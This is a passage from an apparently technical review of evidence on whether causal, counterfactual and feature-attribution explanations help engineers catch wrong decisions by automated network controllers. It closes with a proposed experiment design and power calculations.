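Control rooms in other industries offer only slightly more evidence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in power-grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". One of the first tools in use, GridOptions, suggests several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves the choice to the staff. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports an experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant, in which one group received AI suggestions, including the root cause of a predicted failure, and the other received none.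 The experiment tested the whole support system, so it can't show what the explanation contributed. Research on air traffic controllers, security analysts or on-call cloud engineers may come closer to showing this.

In *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks*, Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues (2026) use software to check whether the explanation for each decision is coherent and consistent with physics before the network acts on the decision. The system can reject or defer doubtful decisions, and it caught a significant fraction of the wrong ones while leaving most of the work automated. Explanations could therefore be useful even if no engineer reads them, but someone still has to judge the deferred cases.

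An operator could run the missing experiment with its own staff. It might ask 20 engineers to approve or reject 40 past decisions, ten of which turned out to be wrong, and show explanations to half of the engineers. That would give 100 judgements of wrong decisions in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 30% if the judgements were independent. They wouldn't be entirely independent, because some engineers are more cautious than others and everyone would see the same ten errors, so a larger trial would be safer. A third group that saw only the controller's confidence score would show whether explanations helped more than the score alone.

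## Whether causal explanations do better

Most of those experiments used explanations that described how a model had reached its output. An engineer deciding whether to put a carrier to sleep needs to know how that will affect delay, so a causal explanation should help more. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers use "causal explanation" for different things. The term may refer to an account generated from a structural causal model, a diagram of what affects body weight, or simply a sentence containing "because".

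### Explaining an agent through the effects of its actions

The best-known evidence in favour of causal explanations concerns *action influence models*, which *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced to explain reinforcement-learning agents. An action influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow is associated with an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. In the running example, delay would have one equation for when the controller puts the carrier to sleep and another for when it keeps the carrier awake. The arrows end at the variables that determine the agent's reward.

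Someone has to draw the causal graph by hand. While the agent trains, software fits the equations to a record of what the agent did and what happened next.

To answer "why did you do that?", the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward. The whole chain could be long, so the software reports only the action's first effect, the reward variables and the variables just before them. For putting a carrier to sleep, the answer might be "to have fewer carriers switched on, because the goal is to use less energy".

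The software answers "why not something else?" by working out the conditions under which the agent would have chosen the other action, then reporting only how they differ from the actual conditions. Madumal and colleagues give an example from the strategy game StarCraft II. An agent with one supply depot built another when it could have built a barracks. The model estimates it would have chosen the barracks if it had already had three depots. The explanation is therefore that the agent needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

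Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people, split into four equal groups. Everyone watched five clips of the agent playing. One group got no explanations, and another got explanations that named a relevant variable the action was likely to increase. The other two got causal explanations, one group's based on a simple graph and the other's on a more detailed one. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none.

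People who saw the simple causal explanations scored an average of 10.90 out of 16, against 8.97 for relevant variables and 8.53 for no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant. Hardly anyone answered "I don't know", so these scores amount to about 5.5, 4.5 and 4.2 correct predictions out of eight. People who saw the more detailed graph averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than either comparison group. The causal explanations did not significantly affect trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case more trust would have been a bad result.

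This is reasonable evidence that causal explanations help people predict what an agent will do, but nobody in the experiment had to catch a bad decision. Drawing the graph by hand was also fairly easy, because the simplified game had nine variables and four actions, far fewer than a network has.

Another weakness is that the explanations come from a model of the game and assume that the agent does whatever best serves its goal. Madumal and colleagues used the fitted equations to predict the agent's next action, and the predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot. An action influence model would also give the same explanation for the load-based and clock-based sleep controllers described earlier, so an engineer could not tell from it which one would fail during a festival.

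### Showing what the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no hand-drawn graph. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the situation that will follow an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second model to work backwards from a later situation to an earlier one. If a user asks why the agent didn't take a different action, the software generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken it.

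In one experiment, 70 people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently, in four scenarios where somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Those who saw the generated pictures identified the problem 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the rest, and took no longer to do so. Random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time.

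This effect is large, and the task resembles an engineer's work after a fault. But Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained the agents on a single layout, so the generated pictures probably showed the room much as it was before anyone tampered with it. Participants could find the problem by spotting the difference. A fault with several interacting causes may not be visible in any one picture. The pictures also raised people's trust in an agent that had just struggled four times in a row, which isn't clearly an improvement.

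For the sleep controller, the equivalent would be to show the engineer a load forecast that would have kept the carrier awake. That could expose a bad forecast quickly, but it wouldn't show how putting the carrier to sleep affects delay.

### When a correct diagram makes decisions worse

The main evidence against causal explanations comes from psychology. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people made better choices when given correct causal information about everyday topics. Participants had no AI advice to accept or reject.

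In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight at college. The options were a walk every weekend, a healthy diet, less television, or avoiding friends. Of the people given no extra information, 88.8% chose the healthy diet, which the researchers counted as correct, compared with 80.1% of those who saw a causal diagram of what affects weight and 82.7% of those who read the same information as text. The diagram seems to have drawn attention to weaker options. The share recommending the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5%, and the share recommending avoiding friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4%.

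Three more experiments added questions about type 2 diabetes and retirement savings.

| Experiment | Topic and participants | Correct without causal information | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight, everyone | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| 2 | Diabetes, people who don't have it | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| 2 | Diabetes, people who have it | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| 3 | Weight, everyone | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| 3 | Diabetes, people with no experience of it | 66.9% | 86.6% |
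| 4 | Retirement savings, everyone | 70.3% | 58.0% |
| 4 | Diabetes, people with no experience of it | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| 4 | Diabetes, people who have it | 100% | 41.7% |

The figures with causal information are for diagrams in the first three experiments, and for diagrams and text combined in the fourth.

Zheng and colleagues suspected that causal information helps newcomers to a topic and hinders people with experience of it, but their direct evidence for this is thin. In the second experiment, 8 of 13 people with diabetes were right without the diagram and 5 of 10 were right with it, a difference that was not significant. The much larger fall in the fourth experiment comes from an analysis of 19 people that the researchers call exploratory.

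Comparing topics gives better evidence because most adults have made decisions about their weight and few have managed diabetes. But weight and diabetes differ in other ways, and each experiment included only one question about each topic. Causal information lowered accuracy on retirement savings whether or not people had managed a retirement plan.

People could probably read the diagrams, because those who saw them were right 81% of the time on invented puzzles about aliens, robots and conveyor belts, where nobody had prior knowledge. The experienced participants also seemed to pay attention to the diagrams, as they spent as long on the questions as everyone else. With a diagram, the share of people who were very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the familiar topic of weight, but rose from 41.7% to 68.8% on diabetes among people with no experience of it.

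A follow-up makes experience look less important. In *Tell me something I don't know*, Kleinberg and Marsh asked five questions about diabetes and found that a diagram lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 60.1% among people without diabetes, much the same group that a diagram had helped in the earlier study. The diagram had no significant effect on the accuracy of people with diabetes.

The harm disappeared when people first tried to explain in detail how diabetes develops and how treatment controls it. A 24-question quiz worked equally well, even when people didn't learn their scores. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that these exercises help people see the gaps in their knowledge. After either exercise, people who saw the diagram still did no better than people who saw none. An operator could try something similar with little effort by asking engineers to describe how a change will affect neighbouring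 cells before showing them a causal diagram of it.

### Small diagrams and large ones

Differences between the diagrams may explain the conflicting results on diabetes better than differences between the people. The follow-up used one diagram for two or three different questions, so some of it was irrelevant to each question.

In *It's Complicated*, Kleinberg and Marsh compared a full diagram of the causes of body weight with small diagrams that showed only the paths relevant to each question. People were right 84% of the time with the small diagrams and 68% of the time with either the full diagram or no diagram. In *Less is more* (2023), they extended the work to 12 topics, from buying a house to donating to charity, and tested the effect of adding two factors to each small diagram. In a later experiment, people chose which diagram to see.

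| Diagram | Correct when researchers assigned it | Correct when people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 64.6% |
| Small | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| Small, plus two factors | 63.3% | 77.0% |
| Full | 58.6% | 69.7% |

The last column is weaker evidence, because people who want a full diagram may differ from people who want a small one. Those who turned down all the diagrams were the most confident on average, and more confident people were slightly less accurate. In a separate experiment, highlighting the relevant paths within the full diagram raised accuracy from 65% to 81%.

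The full diagrams neither helped nor hurt in these experiments, compared with no diagram. Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg, in *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, found that accuracy fell from 76% with two factors in the diagram to 70% with eleven, and hardly changed between two and five. A couple of extra factors therefore don't always make a diagram less useful, and it may matter more which factors they are. Accuracy was higher with diagrams that had a feedback loop (74%) than with those that didn't (69%), which is mildly encouraging for networks because they have many control loops.

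Korshakova and colleagues also surveyed 234 papers on algorithms that discover causal graphs and found none that tested how well people could use the resulting graph to do a task.

The successful small diagrams showed only the paths that led to the right answer. Whoever drew them had to know that answer, and the diagrams nearly gave it away. An operator doesn't know in advance whether a controller's proposal is right. If the software shows only the paths that support the proposal, a small diagram could be correct and still mislead the operator, for example by showing an arrow from sleep to lower energy use and nothing about delay.

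A safer rule would be to show every path from the proposed action to a KPI that the operator has promised to customers, whatever the controller recommends. The diagrams would be somewhat larger, so they might lose some of the benefit that Kleinberg and Marsh found.

Small diagrams can also steer people towards remote causes. In one question, a man wanted to lose weight, and the diagram showed food adverts affecting his diet and his diet affecting his weight. Without the diagram, 96% of people advised him to cook with more vegetables and 1% advised him to fast-forward through television adverts. With it, 55% recommended the vegetables and 44% recommended skipping the adverts. Similarly, an engineer who sees a chain from a bad forecast to a sleeping carrier to high delay might start work on the forecast when they should first wake the carrier.

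### How causal information changes reasoning

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) studied why correct information can lead to worse decisions. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, they asked 337 people to explain their choices on four questions about health and money. People again did worse with the information, answering correctly 61.6% of the time without it, 53.5% with causal text and 50.1% with a diagram.

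People who saw a diagram cited their own knowledge and experience less often than people who were given no extra information. Drawing on what they knew, or considering how practical each option was, tended to go with better choices in the group without extra information, but did not predict a good choice among people who saw a diagram. The diagram may therefore have displaced useful knowledge without fully replacing it.

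With the written information, people whose beliefs partly matched it did worse, while people who saw no match did better. One plausible explanation is that someone who disagrees completely can ignore the information, but someone who half agrees has to reconcile it with what they already believe. However, the study did not assign beliefs at random, so the pattern could have other causes. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and did not check whether people's beliefs were correct.

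Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, separated what people knew about diabetes from what they thought they knew. Actual knowledge was associated with better decisions, and perceived knowledge with worse ones. Simpler diagrams helped regardless of how much people knew.

### "Because" or "if"

Other experiments compare causal explanations with counterfactual ones. In these studies a causal explanation is only a sentence, such as "the carrier went to sleep because the forecast was 22%". The counterfactual version would be "if the forecast had been 30%, the carrier would have stayed awake". In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) argue that the "if" sentence makes people think of both what happened and the alternative,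 while the "because" sentence initially makes them think only of what happened. People should therefore learn more from the counterfactual, but with more effort.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared causal and counterfactual explanations in a study of 127 people, using a simulated app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. Participants first saw the app's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new cases without help. Counterfactual explanations made their predictions more accurate than a bare description of the outcome did, but no more accurate than causal explanations did. People were still more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more.

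An operator that chose between the two formats by asking its engineers which they preferred could therefore increase their trust without improving their understanding. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a simulated insulin app, in which people given contrasting explanations thought they understood the system better, but were no better at predicting what it would do and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. However, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations improved understanding but did not reliably increase trust.

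Warren and colleagues also found that people understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more easily than explanations about quantities. An engineer may likewise find it easier to learn from "if the neighbouring site had been down" than from "if the load had been 8 points higher".

Celar and Byrne ran four experiments with the alcohol app and an app for an unfamiliar subject, chemical safety. In the first experiment, people again rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions no more accurately with them. In the second, people made their own decisions, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. Making decisions is closer to an engineer's job than predicting an app's, so the second result is probably the best argument for the counterfactual format.

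People did better on the familiar subject in those two experiments, where the app was right, but worse on it in the other two, where the app's decisions and explanations were wrong. When the task was to predict the app's decisions, this may be partly because people who knew about alcohol reasonably expected sensible answers from the app. People also rated the wrong explanations as less helpful on the familiar subject, which suggests that they noticed a problem.

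### What carries over to network engineers

Engineers know their subject, so the studies by Zheng, Kleinberg and Marsh are a warning to anyone who plans to show them causal graphs. But the participants were members of the public, and experience of dieting is very different from engineering expertise. Engineers have formal training, regularly read technical diagrams and can see measurements of what their changes did. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people who scored higher on a test of financial knowledge made better decisions overall on the retirement question.

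Automation could make engineers more like those participants over time, if they lose practice and knowledge but still feel like experts. If the diabetes results apply to engineers, this is the combination to worry about.

The task also differed, since people chose from a list of actions rather than accepting or overriding a recommendation. Their diagrams showed which factors raised or lowered others, but not by how much, which an engineer would need to know. The diagrams were also correct, whereas a network's causal graph may be missing arrows.

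The favourable studies are just as hard to apply to network engineers, because their participants were also members of the public, who predicted or diagnosed the behaviour of agents in games. A reasonable guess from all this work is that an engineer with five minutes would gain little from a full causal graph but might benefit from a short statement of how the action will affect the promised KPIs. This guess can only be tested in an experiment with engineers.

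### The missing experiment

The small trial suggested earlier, with engineers reviewing 40 past decisions, could show whether explanations help at all. Comparing causal explanations with other kinds would take about 100 engineers, probably from several operators. Each group should have a similar mix of newcomers and veterans, to test whether explanations that help newcomers harm veterans.

Each engineer would review 40 proposals to put a carrier to sleep, ten of them wrong, with up to five minutes for each. The review would take at most 200 minutes, or two long sessions. The cases should come from a simulator, because a log records only the outcome of the choice that was made. The simulator would run each case twice with the same customers and the same traffic surges, once with the carrier asleep and once with it awake. A proposal would count as wrong if a delay violation occurred in that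 cell or a neighbouring one only when the carrier was asleep.

All the engineers would see the current KPIs, the recommendation and the controller's confidence score. Chance would decide which of four groups each engineer joined:

- no further information;
- a feature attribution;
- an estimate of how sleep would affect delay in this cell and its neighbours, with a range but no reasons;
- the same estimate, plus a small causal diagram of how sleep would produce those effects.

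Comparing the last two groups would show whether engineers benefit from a causal explanation or only need the number. If the diagram added nothing, the operator could spend its money on better estimates instead of explanations.

The errors should include some that each kind of explanation ought to reveal and some that it ought to hide. The researchers could plant two of each of these:

| Planted error | What a feature attribution would probably do | What a causal explanation would probably do |
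|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor reports no load in a busy cell | Reveal it, by giving zero load as the main reason | Hide it, by estimating the effect of sleep in an empty cell |
| The controller learned from data without load, so it treats sleep as safe | Hide it, by showing that sleep lowers the predicted risk | Reveal it, by showing that sleep raises violations |
| Phones will move to a neighbouring cell and crowd it | Hide it, if the controller has no data on the neighbour | Reveal it, by estimating delay in the neighbour |
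| The controller goes by the clock during a late-night festival | Reveal it, by giving the time of day as the main reason | Reveal it, by showing the harm at the current load |
| The causal graph has no arrow to a crowded neighbour | Hide it, if the controller has no data on the neighbour | Hide it, and perhaps reassure the engineer |

The last row matters most for safety. If causal explanations reduced over-reliance from 50% to 30% on the first eight errors but raised it to 70% on the other two, the average would still fall to 38%, hiding the increase in over-reliance when the graph is wrong. The researchers should report each type of error separately.

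The main measures would be over-reliance, under-reliance and the time taken. The researchers could also ask about trust and satisfaction, but shouldn't use the answers to decide which explanations work better. They should test the engineers' knowledge only after the last decision, since Kleinberg and Marsh found that a quiz beforehand can remove the harm the trial is meant to detect.

With 25 engineers per group, each judging ten wrong proposals, the trial would collect 250 judgements per group, though these wouldn't be fully independent. If the correlation between one engineer's judgements is 0.1, the usual correction divides the 250 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, leaving the equivalent of about 130 independent judgements. That gives roughly a 90% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 30%, but less than a 40% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. With only 50 judgements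 per group for each type of error, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more within a type. Different engineers should also see different examples of each error, so that the result doesn't depend on ten particular cases.

A quarter of the proposals would be wrong, probably far more than in routine work, and people look harder for errors when they keep finding them. Operators could follow up by slipping an occasional simulated proposal into the engineers' normal queue for several months, with a block to keep it off the live network.
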